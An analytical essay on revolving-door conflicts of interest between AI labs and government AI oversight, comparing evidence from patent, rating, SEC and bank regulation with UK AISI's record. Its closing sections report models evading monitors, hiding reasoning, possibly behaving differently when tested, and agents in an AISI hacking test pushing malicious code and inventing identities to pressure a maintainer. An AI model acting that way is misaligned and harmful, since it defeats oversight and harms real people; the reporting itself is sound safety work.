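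The reply is also a better answer to the charge of leniency than to the charge of skewed priorities. A worried safety researcher is unlikely to let a dangerous model through, but is quite likely to think that catastrophic risks deserve most of the budget, which is what Deepak P. objects to. Whether that view is a bias depends on how large those risks are, which we can't learn from where someone used to work.

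### What Irving's blinders hid

Irving has said he arrived at UK AISI with "AI lab blinders on", a rare first-hand account of such a bias. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed most of the safety work he would want to do belonged inside AI companies, which had the most advanced models and could work at the largest scale. He now calls that belief "a bad take".

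*Reflections on AISI* explains that some research is easiest to do inside a company because it needs full access to the newest models, and that people who do this research easily mistake it for the part that matters. Shared tastes and "a dose of groupthink" narrow the range of research further, so safety teams at different companies end up pursuing much the same few strategies.

The bias Irving describes was about who could do useful research, not softness towards DeepMind, and it could have done damage in government. A research director who thinks the important safety work can only happen inside labs has little reason to build an independent programme or to fund one elsewhere. The institute would then have depended on the labs for ideas as well as for access. No conflict-of-interest form would have caught this bias, because he had no reason to think of it as a conflict.

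He did change his mind, and his job probably helped. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on one narrow subject, structured arguments that an AI system is safe. By the end he spent 80% of it advising across most of the institute's research teams. Some of his favourite meetings brought machine-learning researchers together with civil servants, lawyers and policy specialists. The essay doesn't say which experience changed his view, but an institute staffed entirely by people from the same few labs would have given him fewer chances to notice his error.

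This one case has limits as evidence. Irving can report only the blinders he has noticed, and he wrote after about two years of advising on much of the institute's work. His new opinion also suits his next job, running an independent research organisation.

### Money from safety philanthropies

Governments can also borrow experts from universities and think tanks, but those institutions have funders too. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes Ben Buchanan's secondment, or temporary posting, to the White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and by then a senior White House official, brought him in under a law that lets federal agencies borrow outside specialists.

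Almost all of CSET's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donors were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. In the White House, Buchanan helped design limits on the export of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those limits. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that secondments of this kind let large AI companies influence policy "from the inside".

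Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper concedes that Buchanan's ties to CSET don't show that its donors dictated his views.

The rest of the evidence is also weak. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the foundation was not paying for his work in the White House. Anthropic's letter came after the policy, and it shows that the company liked the policy, not that the company had asked for it. The limits also cost American chipmakers sales in China, so the limits hardly suited the technology industry as a whole.

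Even if these replies are right, donors tend to support people who already agree with them, which can raise the number of like-minded experts close to power without anyone giving an order. One specialist told Wei and colleagues the same about companies and the academics they fund. A government that borrowed experts from safety think tanks to avoid lab alumni might therefore exchange one set of outside interests for another, and the two can overlap. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits from it personally, but the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

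## Does the prospect of a lab job soften officials in office?

A government can make a recruit sell shares in a past employer, but it can do much less about a future one, because the official may only be hoping for an offer. That hope can also tempt officials who have never worked at a lab. Whether it makes them softer or stricter toward labs is less obvious than critics of the revolving door assume.

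The favour-for-job hypothesis is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. For example, a tester who hopes to join a lab might describe a serious flaw as minor, expecting the lab to return the favour with a job. The skill-signal hypothesis is that officials who want industry jobs work harder and are stricter, to show what they can do. A tester who breaks a lab's safeguards, for instance, demonstrates skills the lab might want to hire. Economists have looked for both effects in finance, patents and medicines, but nobody seems to have done so for AI.

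### What leniency could be worth

A simple formula gives a sense of the temptation:

gain from leniency = change in the chance of a lab job × yearly pay gap × years in the job

UK AISI pays its staff up to £145,000 a year. If a lab would pay an official on that top salary £1,000,000 a year, the official would earn £855,000 a year more there, or £2,565,000 more over three years. If going easy on the lab raised the chance of getting the job by 5 percentage points, leniency would be worth 5% of that total, or £128,250, which is more than ten months' pay at the institute's top salary.

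The lab salary is an assumption, and it is probably too low for some testers, since UK AISI staff told The New York Times about multimillion-dollar offers. Other officials have much less to gain financially from moving. In 2023 the US government was recruiting chief AI officers, who manage an agency's own use of AI. Axios (2023) put the pay cap for these posts at $212,100, compared with about $300,000 for similar work in the private sector. The table applies the formula to several cases, assuming three years in the new job for each.

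| Official | Public pay | Private pay | Effect of leniency on the chance of the job | Gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI tester | £145,000 | £1,000,000 (assumed) | +5 points | £128,250 |
| UK AISI tester with a higher offer | £145,000 | £2,000,000 (assumed) | +5 points | £278,250 |
| US chief AI officer, 2023 | $212,100 | $300,000 | +5 points | $13,185 |
| UK AISI tester, if labs hire for rigour | £145,000 | £1,000,000 (assumed) | −5 points | −£128,250 |

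The 5 points are also a guess, and a high one if they refer to a single report. A tester would more plausibly gain them through a reputation built over a whole posting. Spread over ten evaluations, £128,250 is £12,825 each, which the tester would have to weigh against the risk that a colleague notices.

In the formula, the incentive to be lenient depends on how much leniency changes the chance of a job, not on how high that chance already is. An expert whom three labs have tried to hire gains almost nothing by pleasing one of them. An official with no technical skills, whose prospects at a lab depend on goodwill, has more reason to be lenient. The favour-for-job hypothesis is therefore a bigger worry with policy officials than with most lab alumni, who have already shown they can get a lab job. Many of these alumni also took a large pay cut to enter government, which suggests money matters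 less to them than the formula assumes.

An exception is the former lab employee who wants to return to a particular company, perhaps because friends and an unfinished project are still there. That person has good reason to avoid antagonizing the company.

### When strictness pays

The last row of the table has the opposite sign because a lab might prefer to hire the stricter tester. If leniency lowers the chance of a job by 5 points, it costs the official £128,250, and a purely selfish official would be as tough as possible.

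Labs have an obvious motive to prefer rigorous testers to lenient ones when hiring for technical jobs. They need people who can find flaws before attackers do, and it is hard to tell a tester who gave up early as a favour from one who didn't know what to try next, since both would hand in the same report. UK AISI also passes its detailed findings to the company concerned, so the lab can recognise good work even if the findings aren't made public.

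A lab recruiting for its government relations team wants other things, such as knowledge of how ministers decide and whom to call. A record of being strict with labs might count against a candidate, or the lab might not care. If it pays only for contacts and knowledge, leniency in office doesn't change an official's chance of a job, and the formula gives a gain of zero. The public could still lose out later. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argues that an official who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it wants to argue for caution.

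An official who is strict in order to impress potential employers at the labs may choose tests that show off skill, such as an ingenious attack on a new model, over duller checks that would protect more people.

### Who has left, and for what work

Elizabeth Kelly is the nearest thing to a test case, because she ran an oversight body and then joined a company whose models it tested. She was the first director of the US testing centre, which during her year in charge reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left in early February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office, and joined Anthropic in March (The Daily Beast, *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*). She is Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, a job that Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes as ensuring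 that AI "benefits all humanity".

The short gap looks bad, but the agreements themselves aren't clear evidence for or against a favour to Anthropic. They gave Anthropic a voluntary arrangement instead of a legal duty, but they also gave the government access it had no legal power to demand, and OpenAI accepted an agreement too. The change of president gave Kelly a reason to leave that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Evidence of a favour would be something like softer terms for Anthropic than for OpenAI, or gentler handling of its models.

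Most of the other known moves involve people who never tested a model. The Revolving Door Project names two officials who went to OpenAI from the Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office, which subsidised chip manufacturing. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Labs seem to have hired these people to help sell to government and influence policy, which fits the idea that labs pay for contacts and knowledge.

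The watchdog's tracker can't show much more than that, because its researchers searched for former Biden officials who already worked for AI companies or sat on their boards, which left out officials who went elsewhere. The researchers judged the officials' seniority from their titles and duties, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records.

Nobody has good figures for the wider group either. More than 300,000 federal employees left during the first year of Trump's second term, and Axios' *Where federal workers landed after Trump's purge* (2026) reports that no data track exactly where they went. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that this purge may have forced out some officials who had planned to stay, but argues that well-qualified people could have found work outside AI. That is a fair criticism of their choice of employer, but officials who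 didn't expect to lose their government jobs had less reason to use them to win favor with future employers.

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* comes closer to following a defined group. It studied 27 former chief AI officers and found that federal AI leadership "mostly reinforces existing careers rather than redirecting them". If most of them would have had much the same career anyway, the public post gave them few new career options, and they had less to gain from being lenient in office.

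The finding is only mildly reassuring about oversight bodies. It rests on 27 people, whereas agencies were trying to find more than 400 chief AI officers in late 2023. Those officers buy and manage AI systems, so a favour from one of them would more likely be a contract than a lenient test result. A study of careers would also count a return to a former employer as continuity, even if that employer sells to the government. For example, FedScoop reported that Greg Barbaccia, the Trump administration's top information technology official, was due to leave in August 2026 and return to the data company Palantir, a large federal contractor.

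### Matt Clifford and the two jobs

Matt Clifford wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan and built the taskforce that became UK AISI. He stopped advising the prime minister on AI in 2025, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to lead its dealings with governments outside North America. He was still chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, and planned to keep that post.

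Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. In August they agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he withdrew from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and if ARIA's information did not reach the company. The news that Anthropic had hired him became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the overlap a "clear conflict of interest" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By McDonald's account, Clifford decided to resign on 6 September.

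Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and officials tightened the conditions. ARIA could not form partnerships with Anthropic during that time, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the rules. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* points out that ARIA was already an Anthropic customer through a commercial licence. Anthropic said Clifford had played no part in those dealings. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work.

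Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper. The row was about his holding two jobs at once, whereas the favour-for-job hypothesis is about officials favouring a possible future employer. To test it, MPs would need to know when Clifford first considered working for Anthropic and what he decided between then and 31 July. Onwurah wrote to the government with four questions about him, on ARIA's safeguards, the assessment of the conflict, the protection of confidential information, and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal. None was about his decisions before Anthropic hired him. The Business and Trade Committee also asked what assessment was made before the approval.

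Even with the answers, we might learn little about how Britain tests AI, because ARIA funds research and has no role in supervising labs. Clifford had also given up his advisory post the year before.

The strongest complaint about Clifford comes from the campaigner Tom Darling. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, he argues that British start-ups must now compete for contracts with a lobbyist who has every important politician's phone number. Darling says Clifford got that access because his job was to champion those start-ups. He also worried that ARIA's chair could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Both harms could arise even if an official had been strict in office and done no earlier favours.

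### Why an exit proves so little

If 20 of 100 officials are lenient and the rest are strict, and labs hire half of each group, then 10 of the 50 officials they hire are lenient. That is 20%, the same share as among all 100 officials, so an official's move to a lab is not evidence of how that official behaved in office. It would be evidence only if labs hired lenient and strict officials at different rates, and whether they do is disputed.

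Better evidence would come from decisions officials made before they left. A researcher could compare how an official treated a future employer and its rivals, or how that treatment changed after job talks began. Such comparisons are difficult for anyone outside government because UK AISI keeps much of its work private. The existing evidence about officials' conduct before they leave comes from a handful of individual cases, none of which involves a tester.

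The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments reviewed Rishi Sunak's appointment as a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) says that it considered the risks associated with his "actions and decisions" as prime minister, as well as the information and influence he might offer the company. Examining his decisions in office is the right way to test whether the job was a reward for favours. The committee noted that 14 months had passed since he last had access to government papers, and that the Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. It conceded that it was hard to show that everything he knew was out of date. A review like this relies heavily on what the government already knows about itself, so it is better at catching an obvious favour than a subtle one.

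Ben Buchanan, who helped design the chip export limits that Anthropic favoured, later became an adviser to the company. Anthropic could have wanted him for views he held long before he considered working there. Even so, ambitious officials can see which opinions labs reward, which gives them an incentive to adopt those opinions. The incentive would work slowly, by shifting many people's beliefs, so anyone looking for favours would miss it.

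Dan Driscoll joined OpenAI in November 2026, two months after he resigned as US Army secretary. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reports that Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own. That policy could help OpenAI, but it could equally help hundreds of other software companies. An academic quoted in the article saw the hire as part of OpenAI's effort to strengthen its business with government agencies. However, Driscoll left after widely reported clashes with the defence secretary, which makes it less likely that he timed his resignation for a planned move to a supplier.

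### When the hires annoy the next government

Former officials are less useful to a lab when the other party takes power, and may harm it. Anthropic hired several former Biden staffers in early 2025, which aggravated people in the Trump administration who worked on AI, according to The Information. In June the company was close to hiring a Republican as its top government relations official, but it called off the appointment and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

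The resentment lasted. At the start of March 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto adviser, wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone straight to Anthropic. His post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), an article on a conservative site. When Anthropic later chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another veteran of the Obama White House, to lead its global affairs, The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* described the company's relationship with the US government as "deeply strained".

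The hires probably lost Anthropic some influence, but they can't explain the whole quarrel. The company had also opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws and fought the Pentagon in court. OpenAI had hired more former Biden officials than Anthropic by August 2026, but Sacks's complaint was about Anthropic.

This makes a lab job a less certain reward for an official who does a lab a favour, because a former official who is a valuable contact under one administration can be an embarrassment under the next. Labs can protect themselves by hiring from both parties. OpenAI has hired Driscoll and Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, alongside its many Biden alumni. Anthropic has paid outside lobbyists, including Ballard Partners, a firm with ties to Trump. The Revolving Door Project fears that some of the Biden alumni will return to office. If they do, any leniency would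 come after the lab job, from officials who remember a generous employer and may hope to go back to it.

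## What has the revolving door done in finance, patents and medicines?

The clearest evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide which inventions deserve a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors.

### Patents for future employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiner who decided each one and to any law firm that later hired them. It compared how the same examiner treated different firms and how the same firm fared with different examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, about 8 to 12 extra patents for every 100 applications.

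Better applications from examiners' future employers don't seem to explain the favouritism. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, and the patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality. The favouritism also rose with job growth, averaging 7.4 percentage points in years of weak growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.

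Patent examiners who later joined firms were lenient even towards firms that were only potential employers. Their grant rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. They also favoured firms near their old universities, an area where they tended to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. Someone who is about to ask a firm for a job has an obvious reason not to annoy it, even without a secret deal.

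Other officials may have less opportunity to favor firms that might hire them than junior patent examiners, who decide largely alone and whose busy supervisors approve most of what they submit. But examiners don't need an enormous raise to be tempted. An examiner with two years' service earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and law firms start patent attorneys at up to $160,000. The pay gap between UK AISI and an AI lab is far larger.

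The patent office hires most examiners straight from university, so a ban on hiring from industry would not have prevented this favouritism. An AI oversight body staffed entirely by academics could have the same problem.

### Rating analysts

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Their analysts often move to the firms they rate. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. It found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving, but found no evidence that they inflated other firms' ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

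That study starts with analysts who joined a firm they had rated, so it leaves out the many who found jobs elsewhere. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 ratings they gave between 2000 and 2009 to securities built from pools of loans. She judged their accuracy by how far a separate team at Moody's later corrected their ratings. The average analyst had about a 7% chance of moving to a leading investment bank in any given period. The chance was about 12.5% for an analyst one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues doing similar work.

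Accurate analysts may just be more talented, so Kempf also looked at how the same analyst's accuracy changed when their job prospects did, for example because banks began hiring more. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%, which supports the skill-signal hypothesis.

She found favouritism in the same data. Rating a bank's deals generously made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, but generous ratings did not improve an analyst's job prospects overall. The prospect of leaving seems to have made analysts more careful in general but more lenient towards particular banks.

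### Lawyers who sued companies

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, often leave to defend the kinds of company they used to sue. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms.

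SEC lawyers who left for law firms had achieved results much like their colleagues', except for higher damages in cases that involved damages. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC defence work had been noticeably tougher while at the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a middling firm for such work, those who joined one in the top quarter had obtained 28% higher damages and been about 7% more likely to charge the chief executive.

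None of the 336 lawyers joined a firm they had opposed in court, so the study could hardly have found the kind of favour that patent examiners gave. It also covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring, so it would miss any investigation that a lawyer persuaded colleagues to drop. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in heavily publicised cases, which would have been hard for the SEC to drop, and found none.

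The incentives were also unusual, because a law firm that defends companies gets more business when the SEC is aggressive and so has little reason to resent a tough opponent. An AI lab would bear the burden of strict oversight itself. There was also some evidence that damages were lower when the defending law firms employed many former SEC lawyers, which suggests that officials can have influence after they leave.

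### Counting departures

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad published the best-known research on medicines in the BMJ in 2016. They reported that 15 of 26 cancer and blood-disease drug reviewers who had left the US Food and Drug Administration later worked or consulted for the drug industry. This is a high share, but the study did not compare their drug reviews with those of colleagues who stayed, so it does not show whether they reviewed drugs differently.

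Figures on departures are more informative if they include the timing. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tracked movement between American banks and their regulators. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If banks were paying for leniency, one would expect them to hire more regulators when enforcement was lax. The simplest explanation is that banks facing strict regulators need staff who know the rules. This would give regulators a different bad incentive, to favour complicated rules that make their own knowledge valuable. But data on flows can't show how any individual regulator treated a bank.

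Share prices are just as hard to interpret. Shive and Forster, in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms' shares rose an average of 0.6% on the day they announced hiring a former regulator. Investors might have expected favours from the regulator's old colleagues or better management. Kempf notes that these firms took less risk after such hires, which is more consistent with better management.

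### People who arrive from industry

All these studies concern officials leaving government, but much of the AI dispute is about people joining it from industry. The closest match to a former AI lab employee who tests models for the government is an SEC accountant who used to work for one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). These firms audit most American public companies, and SEC accountants check those companies' financial statements.

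Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, examined more than 19,000 reviews and the careers of over 250 SEC accountants. Among financial statements that companies later had to correct, review teams were about 30% less likely to catch the error if they included someone who had worked for the company's auditor.

The accountants asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that were wrong. When they did ask the right questions, they pushed back less against the company's answers. Yet they were not reviewing a former employer directly and had no money at stake. In *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, Toynbee attributes the effect to professional loyalties that weaken as a regulator gains experience and absorbs new norms. This is much better evidence for cultural capture than Kwak had when he proposed the idea.

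However, most of the SEC's accountants came from the Big Four, so many of the teams that did better presumably also included Big Four alumni, but from a different firm. The study therefore doesn't show that the SEC would catch more errors if it stopped hiring from accounting firms. Its data support keeping alumni away from work connected to their old firm, and for longer than the one year the SEC required.

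*Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?* (Blann, 2023) provides evidence that hiring people with industry experience can strengthen a regulator. Regional directors run the offices that carry out most SEC investigations, and fewer than a fifth of them had worked in finance or accounting. The January 2026 version of the study tracks how offices changed when directors with different backgrounds took over. Directors with financial experience opened 62% more investigations, or four to five more per office each year. They also finished investigations faster, and the effect was larger where financial expertise probably mattered more.

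The size of the effect is uncertain, since Blann's 2023 summary put the increase at 29%. "Financial experience" also includes any job in finance or accounting, not only jobs at companies the SEC regulates. The study shows the value of understanding the subject, and a government could also get that understanding by hiring a machine-learning researcher from a university.

DeHaan and colleagues could trace the earlier careers of a smaller group of SEC lawyers. In this group, they found no clear difference in toughness between lawyers who had come from private law firms and the others. But the test covered only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

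In *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026) collected the careers of 185 executives at 13 national bank supervisors and found that almost 40% had worked in finance. On average, bank share prices did not react when a supervisor appointed someone from finance. In 19 cases, the new executive had once worked for a bank that the supervisor oversaw. That bank's shares rose by about 0.5% on the day of the announcement, but the gain soon disappeared. Competing banks' shares fell, which suggests that investors expected favouritism rather than better supervision for everyone. The study doesn't show that the banks actually received favours.

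### Why the results differ

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reviews this literature and notes that the findings differ from agency to agency. The 2017 version of Kempf's study offers a reason. Researchers who examine how people treated the firm that later hired them tend to find favours, while those who examine only whether people who left had been stricter or softer in general tend to find that they were stricter. Kempf's own results show that both findings can be right.

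Three conditions seem to matter most: whether officials can direct favours to a likely future employer, whether anyone can check their work, and whether employers reward skill or leniency. The table's entries for AI are judgements rather than measurements.

| Officials | Can they favour a likely employer? | Can anyone check their work? | What do employers seem to reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Yes; the law firm's name is on the file | Partly; supervision is light, but later citations give a clue | Experience of the patent office; whether leniency helps is unclear |
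| Rating analysts | Sometimes; 13% joined a bank whose deals they had rated | Yes, once the ratings need correcting | Accuracy in general, generosity at a particular bank |
| SEC trial lawyers | Rarely; none joined a firm they had opposed | Partly; court records are public, but dropped cases are not | Toughness, at specialist firms |
| AI testers | Yes; there are few labs, and testers examine their models | Partly; the lab sees detailed findings, the public much less | Probably skill, for technical jobs |
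| AI Office enforcers | Yes, if they want to work at a lab | Partly; fines are visible, but a decision not to investigate may not be | Unknown |

The middle condition matters for two reasons. Favours are risky when outsiders can check the work, and employers who can check it can reward good work instead of guessing from a candidate's manner or contacts. Kempf points out that checking is harder in government than at a rating agency, because nobody knows how harsh a regulator should be. A rating can be compared with whether the bond later defaults, but there is no correct size to compare a fine with.

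### What carries over to AI

AI has few major employers, so officials who want a job in the industry can more easily tell which companies to favour. The analysts Kempf studied were almost four times as likely to be hired soon by a bank whose products they were not rating as by one whose products they were, which gave them less reason to please any particular bank. A UK AISI tester who wants to work at a leading lab has only a few to choose from, and the institute tests models from several of them. The patent results also suggest that officials are most tempted to favour prospective employers during a hiring boom, such as the present one in AI.

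However, the 8 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications can't be used to estimate how often AI testers would be lenient. Patent examiners make thousands of similar decisions, mostly alone. AI testers make far fewer and usually work in teams, so a deliberate favour would have to get past colleagues. Teamwork protects less against unconscious bias, since the SEC accountants also worked in teams.

The skill-signal results probably apply to testers who want technical jobs, since labs see their findings, but they may apply less to the most sought-after experts. In Kempf's model, people work harder for a possible job when they would gain a lot from getting it and when extra effort greatly raises their chances. Effort makes the most difference when the chance of an offer is about half, and very little when an offer is nearly certain. A junior tester, for whom a lab job is possible but far from assured,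 therefore has much more to gain from extra rigour than a famous researcher whom every lab wants.

The finding about SEC accountants is the most relevant of these to lab alumni. Someone who spent years at a lab could easily ask too few questions about the kind of test that lab's researchers considered settled. The tie would be more direct than the accountants' was, though we don't know how much larger the effect would be. The effect also fades with time, which is a problem for short postings because a new recruit's inside knowledge is most current in the first year or two, when the recruit's loyalties are also strongest.

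Short postings often end in a return to industry, which these studies largely miss because they follow people in or out but seldom both. Colonnello and colleagues found that 23 of 41 European bank supervisors with a finance background who had left office went back to finance, but only one to the same bank. Toynbee cites a more worrying American case, reported by The New York Times in 2021. Tax lawyers from the Big Four joined the US Treasury, drafted rules that benefited their firms' clients, and then returned to their old firms with promotions and raises. The parallel in AI would be a lab employee who writes testing standards in government and then goes back to the lab.

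Voluntary testing is the feature of AI oversight that is hardest to find in these other fields. A company can't opt out of an SEC lawsuit, and an inventor who wants an American patent must go to the patent office. Rating agencies are a closer comparison, because the companies that issue securities pay for the ratings and can shop around for a generous agency. Kempf cites other research linking this arrangement to poor-quality ratings, and thinks the revolving door is unlikely to have been a major cause of them. UK AISI takes no fees from labs, but it depends on them for access, which puts similar pressure on all its staff.

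The studies of individual examiners, analysts and lawyers can't measure that kind of pressure, because they compare people doing the same job. If everyone in an agency were equally lenient, the comparison would show no difference.

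## Has Britain's AI Security Institute been lenient or rigorous?

Leniency that runs through a whole institution can only show up in that institution's record. UK AISI is the obvious one to examine because it has more money than any similar body and advertises the former lab employees on its staff. It has been tough on the labs in its published findings. It also depends heavily on the labs, but mostly because it has no legal powers, and it would depend on them at least as much if it had never hired their former employees.

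### Staff, money and Leung's two jobs

The AI Security Institute's staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times. Neither the newspaper nor the institute's website gives the share who came from labs. The institute's reputation as a home for lab alumni comes from its leaders, especially Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving. But they never ran it alone. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until August 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

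The government has backed the institute with £360 million, enough for about five and a half years at its current budget. One year's budget is nearly nine times the US testing centre's funding for 2026. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. These resources make it less dependent on the labs in one respect, because it can afford long, expensive tests without charging the companies it examines. But they don't give it access to models that a lab chooses not to share.

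Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. This had an obvious advantage for Downing Street, because an alarming test result could reach the prime minister without passing through layers of officials. But it also left her poorly placed to question the institute's work. If her team had cleared a model too quickly, she would also have been the adviser responsible for noticing. And because the institute needs the labs' goodwill, she had a reason to be wary of advising ministers to confront them.

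No public evidence shows that she softened her advice for OpenAI or anyone else. A professor in the same two jobs would have faced the same conflict, so it came from combining the posts rather than from hiring someone from a lab.

### What the testers have found

The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times. Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. This record rules out the crudest kind of capture, in which testers pass models without real scrutiny. It is weaker evidence of how hard the testers tried, since a team that always stopped at the first weakness would have the same record.

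The labs' own accounts give a better idea of how deep the tests go. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises what OpenAI and Anthropic reported in October 2025. UK AISI had found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters. Anthropic altered the design of its classifiers after British and American testers attacked several versions of them. Both companies had more reason to publicise flaws they had fixed than to mention any they had left alone.

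The institute's best-known evaluation is of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. In the same period, it reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would usually need 20 hours.

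The six days are counted from Anthropic's announcement, not from when the testers got the model, so they don't show how long the evaluation took. The evaluation is also weaker evidence against capture than it looks, because Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos was dangerous. Confirming this was unlikely to embarrass the company, so a lenient institute would have been as willing to publish as a strict one.

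Findings that a lab would rather not see published are more telling, and in December 2026 the institute published one that affects every lab. Labs increasingly release AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A common safeguard is a second AI system that monitors the agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and tries to block harmful steps. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this safeguard is weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. No other method can yet fully replace reading that reasoning. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

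In May the institute predicted that oversight would erode, and it then tracked properties relevant to oversight in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This is awkward for labs that rely on monitors, and they can't fix it as quickly as they might fix a gap in a filter. However, the finding is a warning about the whole industry, which is easier on each lab than a verdict on its own product would be.

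### The accident of August 2026

On 4 August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and systems in a small number of runs during one of its own hacking evaluations. Researchers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) attributes the actions to agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the worst case, according to the institute's description in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026), an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it.

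The testers were not being lenient. If anything, they had made the evaluation too realistic. They reported the accident themselves and paused their riskiest hacking tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), they then restricted internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how they design them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October they could resume most of their testing.

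The accident also led to a disagreement between the institute and Anthropic. Both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they differ over why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour proves little. The disagreement suggests that the institute does not simply defer to the labs.

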